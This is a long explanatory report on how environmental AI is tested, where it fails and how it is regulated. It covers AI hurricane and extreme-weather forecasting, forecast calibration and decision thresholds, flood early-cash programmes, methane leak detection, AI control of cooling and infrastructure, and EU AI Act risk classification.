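Human forecasters also make forecasts steadier. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped from one run to the next while the official forecast shifted gradually east. A county can't reverse an evacuation order every six hours. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's hurricane operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

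Other AI models did much worse. Local 10's hurricane specialist called ECMWF's learned model "absolutely atrocious" at forecasting intensity, because a forecaster could have done better by assuming each storm would behave like an average one. The 2026 Atlantic season added few new test cases. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reported ten named storms and a single hurricane, Isaias, the fewest hurricanes since 1925. DeepMind's model signalled a full week in advance that Isaias might form.

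### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A physics model can simulate a storm stronger than any on record because its equations apply to storms that have never happened, but an AI model trained on past weather may have no basis for predicting one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by leaving strong storms out of a model's training data and then using it to forecast some.

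The researchers used FourCastNet, a machine-learning model, and data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In one version of the training data, they deleted every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed storms of about Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller dataset, they made another version that lost a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. In two further versions, they removed strong storms from one ocean only. They trained five copies of the model on each dataset, including the full one, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

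| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | Much the same |
| Strong storms removed throughout the tropics | Storms barely strengthened past 980 hPa; Category 5 begins at 970 |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean only | Weaker than with full data, but many storms in that ocean passed 970 hPa |

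The models trained without strong tropical storms predicted that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would reach only Category 3. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The output gave no sign that these forecasts were unreliable. The models did about as well as those trained on the full data at predicting ordinary weather and storm paths, so an average score would have hidden this tail risk.

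The one-ocean results are more encouraging. A model trained on strong storms in the Atlantic could partly forecast them in the western Pacific, where the physics is similar. Strong winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low central pressure, but training on them did not help because they get their energy in a different way. The model seems to need examples of the same kind of event, but not necessarily from the same place.

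Sun and colleagues studied one model and one kind of weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in several learned models and other kinds of weather. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke a local record for that month set in 1979–2017, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. Most of the learned models beat ECMWF's physics model on average temperature error, but the physics model forecast the records better at almost every range. The learned models' errors also grew as the weather exceeded the old record by more, as if something limited how extreme their forecasts could be. Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly, in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme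 weather forecasts*.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair, because its AI models did not predict the same thing as the physics model. The AI models were trained to minimise the square of their error, and the best forecast under that rule is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, the best forecast is 37°C. If the local record is 38°C, the model will not forecast a record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. A single run of a physics model follows one possible course of the weather, so it may forecast 40°C.

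Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two Google AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on all the heat records of 2022. For three-day forecasts, the AI ensembles' probabilities of a record were 24% and 21% more accurate than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. Much of that gap came from a known fault in the physics ensemble, whose forecasts are too similar to each other. A standard statistical correction reduced its share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles were still more accurate overall.

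The reply is convincing about heat records but doesn't refute the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so it appears many times in the training data of a global model. The one-ocean versions of the experiment were similar, and the model partly succeeded in those. Nobody has yet shown that a learned model can forecast an event of a strength and kind that appears nowhere in its training data.

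*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's newer ensemble predicted the location of about 90% of the 41 cyclones that could be compared in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics ensemble. But Google's ensemble underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately. The AI models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the rarity of such storms explains only part of the error. A coarse grid also blurs the small core of a storm, where the winds are strongest.

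That part of the problem can be fixed. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained a second program on AIFS's past errors. They tested it on storms from 2025, which were not in its training data. On average, forecast winds were almost 29 knots too low before the correction and about 2 knots too low after it. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23. But the correction was still a prototype during the 2026 season, and because it was also trained on past storms, it may handle an unprecedented one no better than AIFS does.

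### Warnings that reached people

A better forecast helps only if somebody acts on it, just as better advice to Kenyan clinicians did not clearly help their patients. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers the probability that the monsoon would reach their area in a given period. Farmers who sow after the first rains can lose their seed if a dry spell follows. *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, describes how researchers compared the available models, chose AIFS and a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, and blended their forecasts with historical rainfall records.

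The year was a hard test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that both models, starting from the weather of 20 May, predicted the early rain and then the dry period of almost three weeks over much of central India. This is strong evidence of accuracy in one unusual season, but it doesn't show how many farmers waited to sow or what they gained by waiting. According to Outlook Business, India launched more local forecasts in 2026, with a stated error of around four days.

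The harm from a false flood alarm depends on how people respond to it. Google says its Flood Hub covers areas where 2 billion people live, in more than 150 countries. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, uses such forecasts to pay people before a flood so that they can move or protect their property. During Cyclone Freddy in Mozambique, a Google model predicted dangerous river levels, and GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages. Those villages did not flood severely. The mistake used up about $940,000 that might have helped people who were flooded, but it injured nobody, and poor families kept the money. A false alarm that made them abandon their homes would have harmed them more.

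In Nigeria's Kogi State, GiveDirectly used smaller areas and more checks to decide when to send cash before floods. It paid only if the forecast showed at least 20% of a community's land under water, and staff compared the forecast with what residents saw on the river. In 2024, it enrolled 38,000 people in advance and sent early cash to 3,250 of them. Anticipation Hub's *From early warnings to anticipatory action* reports that thousands of families received about $105 in 2025, weeks before the water peaked, and that the project's own evaluation found less hunger and faster recovery.

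The best independent evidence for early payments comes from a programme that did not depend on AI. In *The importance of being early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied households in Bangladesh that received cash five days before a flood peaked, based on hydrological modelling. These households were better off during the flood and three months later, and lost fewer possessions. AI could extend such programmes to rivers without good conventional forecasts, if its forecasts are accurate enough there. GiveDirectly's humanitarian manager told the news outlet Rest of World, in an article carried by The Xylom, that early cash needs more scientific evidence. The charity planned a randomised trial in Bangladesh for 2026.

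### Finding methane leaks

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, and oil and gas sites sometimes leak plumes of it large enough for satellites to detect. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses an AI system called MARS-S2L to search satellite images for these plumes. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* (Vaughan, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2024, since revised) reports a test of the system at 697 sites that were not in its training data. The system found 78% of the plumes and had a false positive rate of 8%.

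Most images show no plume, so those rates produce many false alarms, as in screening for a rare disease. If 50 of 1,000 images contained a plume, the system would find 39, miss 11, and wrongly flag 76 of the 950 clean images. Only about a third of its alerts would be correct. UNEP's analysts therefore check each detection before anyone contacts a government or company. Human review is fairly easy here because an analyst can compare the image with earlier ones of the same site and has no patient waiting.

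Vaughan and colleagues report 1,015 notifications in 20 countries and six persistent leaks that operators permanently fixed. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane* (2025) found that governments and companies responded to about 12% of UNEP's alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. The gap between notifications and repairs has little to do with the AI's accuracy. A more sensitive detector would find more leaks, but most alerts already get no response. This fits Aguirre's view of climate change as a coordination problem.

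### Designing materials

Better batteries and solar cells need new materials, and AI can propose candidates far faster than chemists can make them. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, AI planned recipes, robots carried them out and software identified the results. In 2023, the team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It argued that the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

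Nobody was hurt, and other chemists could correct the record because the team had published its measurements. But the case shows the risk of counting AI's discoveries as climate benefits. Even a truly new compound has to be useful, affordable and possible to manufacture before it replaces any fossil fuel.

### Controlling cooling systems

Data centres and large buildings use a lot of electricity to stay cool, and the settings of their pumps, fans and chillers affect one another in ways that are hard to work out by hand. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. At that stage, the AI made recommendations and operators decided whether to follow them.

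In 2018, Google let the AI control data-centre cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the settings that would use the least energy within a list of safety limits. The data centre's ordinary control system checked the instructions before carrying them out, and operators could take over at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. Like the insulin controller, this is a narrow system with considerable autonomy, but a wrong setting would usually cost money or damage equipment rather than injure someone, and operators would have time to notice a room warming up.

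Those figures come from the company's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments at two outside facilities, where the AI again controlled the equipment and saved about 9% of the cooling energy at one and 13% at the other. The researchers worked for Google and DeepMind, so this is not independent evidence either, but it is probably a better guide to the savings in an ordinary building. If cooling uses a third of a building's electricity, the total bill would fall by 3% or 4%.

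Letting AI act on a power grid or a city's water supply is much harder to do safely than letting it run a cooling plant, because one bad instruction can affect many people at once. These uses have the risk profile of System B, and a cooling plant's good record is weak evidence that they would be safe.

### AI's own emissions and the savings claimed for it

A learned weather model uses less energy than the physics model it partly replaces, but it is not clear that AI as a whole saves energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use, but it is the main reason for the growth.

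The IEA also estimated what would happen if industries everywhere adopted existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and buildings more efficiently. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, made a similar estimate for electricity, food and cars, and got a higher figure.

| | Carbon dioxide per year | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from data centres' electricity, 2024 | About 180 million tonnes | Estimate of actual emissions |
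| The same in 2035 | 300 million tonnes, or 500 million if AI grows very fast | Projection |
| Savings in 2035 if existing AI uses spread widely (IEA) | About 1,400 million tonnes | Scenario |
| Savings in 2035 in three sectors (Stern and colleagues) | 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes, including other greenhouse gases | Scenario |

On these numbers, AI could prevent several times the emissions that data centres produce, but only the first row describes something that has happened. The IEA cautioned that nothing ensures such wide adoption, and that people might use more energy if AI makes it cheaper. For example, self-driving cars could draw passengers away from trains. The emissions are also much more certain than the savings, because companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on millions of factories, drivers and building owners changing what they do.

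In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a February 2026 report for a group of environmental organisations, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. One popular figure, that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, came from a consulting firm's experience with its clients. Joshi found no case in which a consumer product such as Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable reduction in emissions.

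Groups that campaign against the growth of data centres paid for the report, and a claim without a citation may still be true. Joshi's stronger point is that companies use the record of small, specialised programs to defend the energy use of large generative ones. The AI that forecasts floods or adjusts a chiller accounts for very little of the demand for new data centres, so most of its benefits would remain if chatbots grew more slowly.

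Nobody has measured the total emissions that AI has avoided worldwide. A meter can record a data centre's electricity use, but avoided emissions are the difference between what would have been emitted without the AI and what was emitted with it. Engineers can estimate that difference for one building by switching between the AI and the old controller and comparing similar days. No such comparison exists for the world economy, so worldwide estimates rest on assumptions about how quickly AI will spread and how people will respond to it.

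## How is environmental AI checked for safety?

No single regulator oversees environmental AI the way one oversees medical devices. National weather services test their own forecasting models. Utilities test the software that runs pumps and power lines, under a mix of safety law, cybersecurity rules and voluntary guidance. A company that searches satellite images for methane leaks may not need anyone's approval. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, considers rigorous verification essential before a weather service relies on an AI product, but its expert bodies are still developing ways to compare AI models with physics-based ones.

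This leaves suppliers a lot of freedom in how they present their results. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. A supplier can do this even with accurate numbers, by reporting only the variables, regions and periods on which its model does best. Bröcker and colleagues want a regulatory framework that separates reliable models from unreliable ones. They suggest independent reports like those consumer groups publish, perhaps with professional societies doing the checking.

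### How a weather service tests a new model

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics model and introduced a second version of its AI model, AIFS. The two had to change together because AIFS takes its starting point from the physics system, and the upgraded system represents sea ice and the ocean differently. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old AIFS made worse forecasts when researchers gave it the new starting points. Improving the physics model had caused distribution shift for AIFS, and the researchers caught it because they tested the combination before anyone depended on it.

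They retrained AIFS with five months of data from a prototype of the new physics system, then tested it on past weather. For January to March 2026 they compared the old and new versions across many variables, regions and forecast lengths. A skill score expresses such a comparison as one number:

skill = 1 − (error of the new model ÷ error of a reference model).

A score of 0.05 means 5% less error than the reference, and a negative score means more error. Most results improved over the first five days, but errors in Arctic surface temperature rose by as much as 30% when measured against the physics system's own estimate of the weather. The new version also smooths its forecasts less, which slightly lowers its average accuracy. ECMWF accepted the lower accuracy because it considered the less smoothed forecasts more useful, which can't be determined from skill scores alone.

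Weather services also run a new model alongside the existing one for a time, so that users can try its forecasts without depending on them. According to ECMWF, this phase began on 18 February for the physics model and on 14 April for AIFS, which had four weeks of it. Neither those weeks nor the January to March comparison fell in the Atlantic hurricane season.

A weather agency may launch an AI model with a known weakness. When NOAA launched its main AI model, it disclosed that the model was weak at forecasting cyclone intensity, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Six months later, it added websites that track its AI models' accuracy, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026). No outside body had to approve the launch, but it was still reasonable because NOAA kept its physics models running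 and forecasters could rely on those for intensity.

The forecaster who issues the warning is the last check. WMO says human experts are responsible for evaluating an AI model's output, and it wants national services to remain the authoritative source of public warnings. Forecasters have some advantages over a doctor reviewing an AI diagnosis. They can compare several models, and they find out within days which was right.

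Passing tests on past weather is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a physics model. Engineers build a physics model to obey certain laws, such as the conservation of mass, so they know there is a mistake if it breaks one. An AI model has at best learned to behave as if those laws held. Bröcker and colleagues conclude that when an AI model behaves well in one storm, there is less reason than with a physics model to expect the same in the next. Most published evaluations also cover only one year or a few, too short a period to include many extremes like those that the models trained without strong cyclones got wrong.

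### Calibration

Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single day can't show whether a probability was right. If a service forecasts a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. Over many days, though, it should rain on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Forecasts that match the observed frequencies are called calibrated.

ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* gives an example from its physics ensemble, using four-day forecasts of temperatures more than 8°C above normal. Events given a 20% chance happened about 35% of the time, and events given a 90% chance happened about 65% of the time, though there were very few 90% forecasts.

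Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who says "10%" every day is perfectly calibrated and tells people nothing about tomorrow. A common measure that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower is better.

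A forecasting service can often correct poor calibration by relabelling its forecasts. If events forecast at 20% keep happening 35% of the time, it can publish 35% instead. This correction can change which model looks better. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the probability scores of ECMWF's AI and physics systems at weather stations. Before correction, the physics system scored better in every region and at every forecast length. After correction, the difference was not statistically significant at more than 70% of the stations.

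### When a small error in probability is dangerous

Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse can move the stock to safety for 20,000, which would prevent a loss of 1,000,000 in a flood. Moving it costs 20,000 whether or not the flood comes. Leaving it costs nothing if the river stays low and 1,000,000 if it floods, so if the chance of a flood is *q*, the average cost of leaving it is *q* × 1,000,000. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the general rule. With a protection cost *C* and a preventable loss *L*, a user who wants the lowest average cost should act when

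*q* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The owner should therefore move the stock when the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the model's estimate is 1% but the true chance is 5%, the owner leaves the stock in place, accepting an expected loss of 50,000 to save 20,000.

An error of four percentage points barely affects the Brier score. On a day with a true flood risk of 5%, the expected score is 0.0475 for a correct forecast and 0.0491 for a forecast of 1%. A model can easily make up that difference on other forecasts. The next table compares two invented models over six days. The true chance of a flood is 5% on five of the days and 50% on the other.

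| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the five days with a 5% chance | 1% | 5% |
| Forecast on the day with a 50% chance | 50% | 40% |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0826 | 0.0829 |
| Days on which the owner moves the stock | 1 | 6 |
| Expected cost to the owner | 270,000 | 120,000 |

Model A has the better score, but an owner who follows it can expect to pay more than twice as much. Model B's larger error does no harm because 40% and 50% are both far above the owner's threshold.

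Many real thresholds are low. The examples Richardson collected include about 3% for farmers protecting drying raisins, 2% to 5% for fruit growers, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for councils gritting roads in winter. These users depend on the accuracy of small probabilities, which ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* warns are often too low. An ensemble also gives only coarse estimates in this range. If one of ECMWF's 51 AI forecasts shows a flood, the simple count gives a probability of 1.96%, just below the warehouse owner's threshold. If none does, the true chance may still be 1% or 2%.

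*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a single AI forecast for the next day helped only users with thresholds between about 6% and 56%, while an ensemble helped those between 1% and 89%. The warehouse owner would benefit only from the ensemble. For rain and wind, the models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) offered little or no benefit to users with thresholds below 1%, who have the most to lose relative to the cost of protection.

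The results are better for some practical decisions. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) examined when electricity companies should send out repair crews before a storm. AI forecasts helped most at a threshold of 2.2%, close to the warehouse owner's. At that threshold, forecasts made one day ahead achieved about 38% of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring, and those made five days ahead achieved 30%.

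An average can also hide errors in the weather that does the most damage. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS was much better than the physics model at forecasting 1 to 10 mm of rain, but markedly underpredicted heavier rain, which matters most to flood forecasters.

One remedy is to judge models by the decisions they lead to. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared an AI ensemble with ECMWF's physics ensemble this way, using simulated users who had to protect crops from frost, protect people from heat or promise a supply of wind power. The model with better ordinary scores did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking could change even between similar tasks. They had to invent the users' costs because they found no published ones. A weather service would have the same difficulty, since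 it serves millions of people with different thresholds.

Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. If a river has a 5% chance of flooding each time the model says 1%, a run of days without floods could make the model look accurate by chance. Ruling out a 5% chance with 95% confidence would take 59 independent forecasts of 1% without a flood. Collecting them would take about six years for a river that gets ten such forecasts a year, but ECMWF has updated AIFS at least twice since launching it in February 2025. Services can speed this up by pooling many rivers or running the current model on past years. But a pooled figure may be wrong for a particular river, and the model may have trained on those years.

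The rule assumes that people can put a price on the harm and care only about their average cost, which suits a company with many warehouses better than a family deciding whether to leave home. It also produces many false alarms. An owner who moves the stock whenever the chance is exactly 2% will do so for nothing 49 times out of 50. That may be the cheapest policy, but people who have left home for nothing several times may ignore the next warning.

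### Places with few measurements

All of these checks require someone to record the actual weather. In *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues set out to correct the belief that environmental AI is objective because its data come from observations. They grouped the ways environmental AI can go wrong into problems with training data, problems with models, and effects on scientists and society.

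Their examples of bad data are mostly American. People report hail and tornadoes more often near towns and roads, so a model trained on those reports may learn that hail is more common where people live. The national weather radar network has gaps, some over parts of the Southeast where many Black people live. Owners of a popular low-cost air-quality sensor live in richer and whiter areas than average. Storms also destroy instruments and cut their power, so data can be missing for the events that matter most.

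Environmental AI may have fewer adversaries than banking software, but some of the bad data was deliberate. Someone filled a public storm-reporting app with false wind reports that traced the border of Alabama, and people committing insurance fraud have a reason to report damage that never happened.

McGovern and colleagues describe problems with a commercial model that predicted earthquake damage in Seattle. Three versions gave very different maps for the same imaginary earthquake, partly because of programming errors such as counting each flat in a tower block as a separate building. The city had nearly finished planning its emergency shelters using the first version and had to revise the plans. Nobody had tested the product properly before the city began to use it.

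Later work has examined the gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, explain that the ERA5 training data cover the whole globe but depend more on a physics model where there are few observations. An AI model trained on the data for those places partly learns the physics model's mistakes. They cite research by Linsenmeier and Shrader which found that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. Another study they cite found that AIFS improved on the physics model more in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

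The evidence is mixed. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, compared six AI models by country and income group, and found larger errors in high-income countries for forecasts 48 hours or more ahead. One likely reason is that many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where the weather changes more from day to day than in the tropics. But they also used ERA5 as the correct answer. Where ERA5 is wrong, a model that repeats its error would score well, so this test could miss the problem that Mozaffari and colleagues describe.

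In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this by checking forecasts for Africa against three rainfall records that combine satellite data with rain gauges. After calibration, the AI models were typically about 5% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble. They did better in wet regions and worse in dry highlands, where the physics model's finer grid represents mountains more accurately. The rainfall records are also uncertain, because Africa has few rain gauges and their number is falling. The test years overlapped with some of the AI models' training data, which may have inflated their scores.

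AI makes forecasting cheaper for countries that cannot afford a supercomputer, but it doesn't replace rain gauges. Nath and colleagues point to growing evidence that AI forecasts lose at least as much accuracy as physics forecasts when observations are scarcer. A country with few instruments could therefore receive a worse forecast and be less likely to discover that it is worse.

### When AI controls equipment

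A weather service can run a new model beside the old one for months without its mistakes affecting anyone. Engineers can't fully test a controller this way. They can record the commands it would have sent to a pump, but not how the water system would have responded or what the controller would have done next. People also have less time to correct a controller's mistakes. A flood forecast issued days ahead gives people time to question it, while a command to a valve or circuit breaker can take effect in seconds.

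The most detailed official advice on this is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, published it on 3 December with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as dam gates and water treatment plants. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in this setting, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

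For example, suppose a water company wants AI to adjust the chlorine dose in its drinking water. Following CISA's advice, the company would first ask whether ordinary automation could do the job. If not, it would test the AI on equipment separate from the public supply, starting with simple simulations and moving on to real controllers. It would set safe limits for the dose and have a person step in when the AI approached them. The conventional controller would stay ready to take over. Staff would check the AI against other sensors. They would also keep practising running the plant without it, because CISA expects heavy reliance on AI to erode manual skills.

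The company would also send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network, so that hackers could not reach the pumps through the AI. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) warned water utilities the next day that attackers increasingly target such equipment.

CISA's firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because they can make up plausible but false information. It expects operators to use these models mainly for business tasks, and to use narrower predictive models closer to the machinery.

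CISA recommends limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, but it recognises that a problem can escalate before the operator notices. Human approval is therefore a better safeguard for a maintenance schedule than for a process that changes every second, which needs automatic limits as well. Operators also need to know how many false alarms to expect for each real fault. When faults are rare, most alarms may be false, as in screening for a rare disease.

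The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to choose the thresholds at which a plant should stop using AI. It acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mainly suit office and business computing, and warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. Other rules apply whether or not a utility uses AI. For instance, American grid operators must follow reliability and cybersecurity standards, and water companies must keep contaminants below legal limits. The EU's AI Act classes some AI safety components in infrastructure as high-risk and adds duties for them. Rules about results, such as contaminant limits, hold a company responsible for bad water but don't specify how much testing an AI controller needs beforehand.

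### Harm to ecosystems and across borders

Suppose a hydropower company lets AI decide when to release water from a dam. One spring the AI holds back too much, the river downstream falls while fish are spawning, and most of the eggs die. A patient injured by a medical device can complain or sue, but a public authority, a fishing community or an environmental group has to act on behalf of the fish, and needs a legal right to do so. It also has to show what the AI changed. Fish numbers rise and fall for many reasons, so without earlier counts it may be impossible to prove that the dam caused the loss.

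Some laws already cover this kind of damage. A 2004 EU directive makes operators of certain activities pay to prevent and repair serious damage to protected species, water and land, and lets environmental groups ask the authorities to step in. Under such a law, the company that runs the dam is responsible first, even if another company built the AI, though the dam company may try to recover the money from the developer. Following CISA's advice to record the AI's decisions separately from people's would help establish whether the AI or an employee closed the gates.

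If the river crosses a border, the victims may live under a different government from the company. International law has dealt with similar cases that did not involve AI, as in 1941, when a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. Courts have since held that countries must take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming their neighbours. There is no agreed standard for testing AI controllers, so it is unclear how much testing would count as reasonable care.

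A forecasting model may come from abroad, but under WMO's approach, a national weather service remains responsible for its warnings whoever built the model. Mozaffari and colleagues warn that poorer countries may come to depend on models they cannot audit, control or adapt. The weather service in such a country could be held responsible for failing to warn of a flood that a foreign company's model missed because it was trained on very little local data.

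WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* reports that the organisation's members acknowledged large differences in forecasting ability between countries and agreed to help poorer ones use AI. In one pilot project, forecasters in Malawi run a Norwegian AI model themselves and compare it with their existing forecasts. This gives them their own evidence about when to trust the model, but it doesn't settle who would compensate people if the model missed a flood.

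## How do laws and experts rank AI uses by danger?

Governments sort AI uses into classes so that the most dangerous ones get the most checking. A company that lets AI run a dam may face strict legal duties or none, depending on its system's class. Governments broadly agree that medical diagnosis should rank near the top. They agree less about environmental uses, partly because some of their schemes count only harm to people and property.

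### Two routes to "high-risk" in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices and puts many of its strictest duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use appears on a list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released in May for public comment, explains both routes with examples.

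The product route has two conditions. First, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before it is sold. A safety component is a part whose purpose is to protect people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission gives the example of AI that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. Saving fuel isn't a safety function, but the AI still counts as a safety component if its failure could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only times the heating doesn't count if its failure would just cause discomfort or higher bills.

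Most AI that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients, such as Paige's prostate cancer software, is high-risk by this route because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Software in the lowest device class does not meet the second condition, because its makers can certify it themselves.

A change in device law can therefore change a product's status under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the Commission's December 2025 reform proposal would move some software into lower device classes. Software moved into the lowest class would no longer be high-risk by the product route, although its errors would hurt patients just as much.

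The other route is a list of specific uses in eight areas, such as education, policing and critical infrastructure. Neither health care nor the environment is one of the eight, although emergency triage appears under essential services. A company can claim an exemption if its system does only a minor task, such as preparing material for a person to assess, and does not profile people. The company must document its reasoning and register the system.

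The European Commission explains that high-risk systems must have human oversight, so a company can't avoid the high-risk label just by having a person approve the output. Under the FDA's policy on software that advises clinicians, by contrast, a professional's ability to check the advice helps keep a product out of device review.

A system's risk class depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it. However, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not protect a company whose marketing invites them. An organisation that adapts a general chatbot for a listed high-risk use also takes on the maker's legal duties, as a hospital might if it set one up to rank emergency patients.

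### Emergencies and wildfires

AI that decides which emergency patients come first is high-risk whether or not it counts as a medical device. If it assesses patients clinically, it usually comes under the product route, and if it only ranks them, it is on the list of high-risk uses. The list also covers software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, even when it only alerts a call-taker who makes the decision.

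The European Commission excludes other hospital and emergency software from the list, including programs that book appointments, estimate healing times for planning beds, or transcribe calls from people who are hard to understand. The last exclusion is debatable. A transcription program doesn't judge how urgent a call is, but if it leaves out the words "not breathing", the call-taker may misjudge the urgency.

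For wildfires and floods, the class depends on how closely the AI's output is tied to sending out crews.

| What the AI does | Class in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire could spread, or identifies areas likely to flood | Not high-risk |
| Interprets fire or flood risk in advance to help place crews and equipment, with analysts and a commander confirming the plan | On the list, but exempt as preparation |
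| Predicts a fire's path and sends crews or clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk |

All three systems could use the same forecasting model. The distinction makes sense if people who receive only a forecast have time to compare it with other information. It works less well when they have no other information. A village that relies on one flood model could suffer badly if the model misses a flood, but the model would still be in the top row.

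AI systems for weather forecasting, methane detection and animal counting generally fall outside both routes, so their makers would not have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Other laws may still apply.

### Water, electricity and farms

AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the European Commission's narrow reading, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property, and its user must be an operator that an EU country has identified as critical under a separate law. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water company that has been identified as critical but not at a small company that has not.

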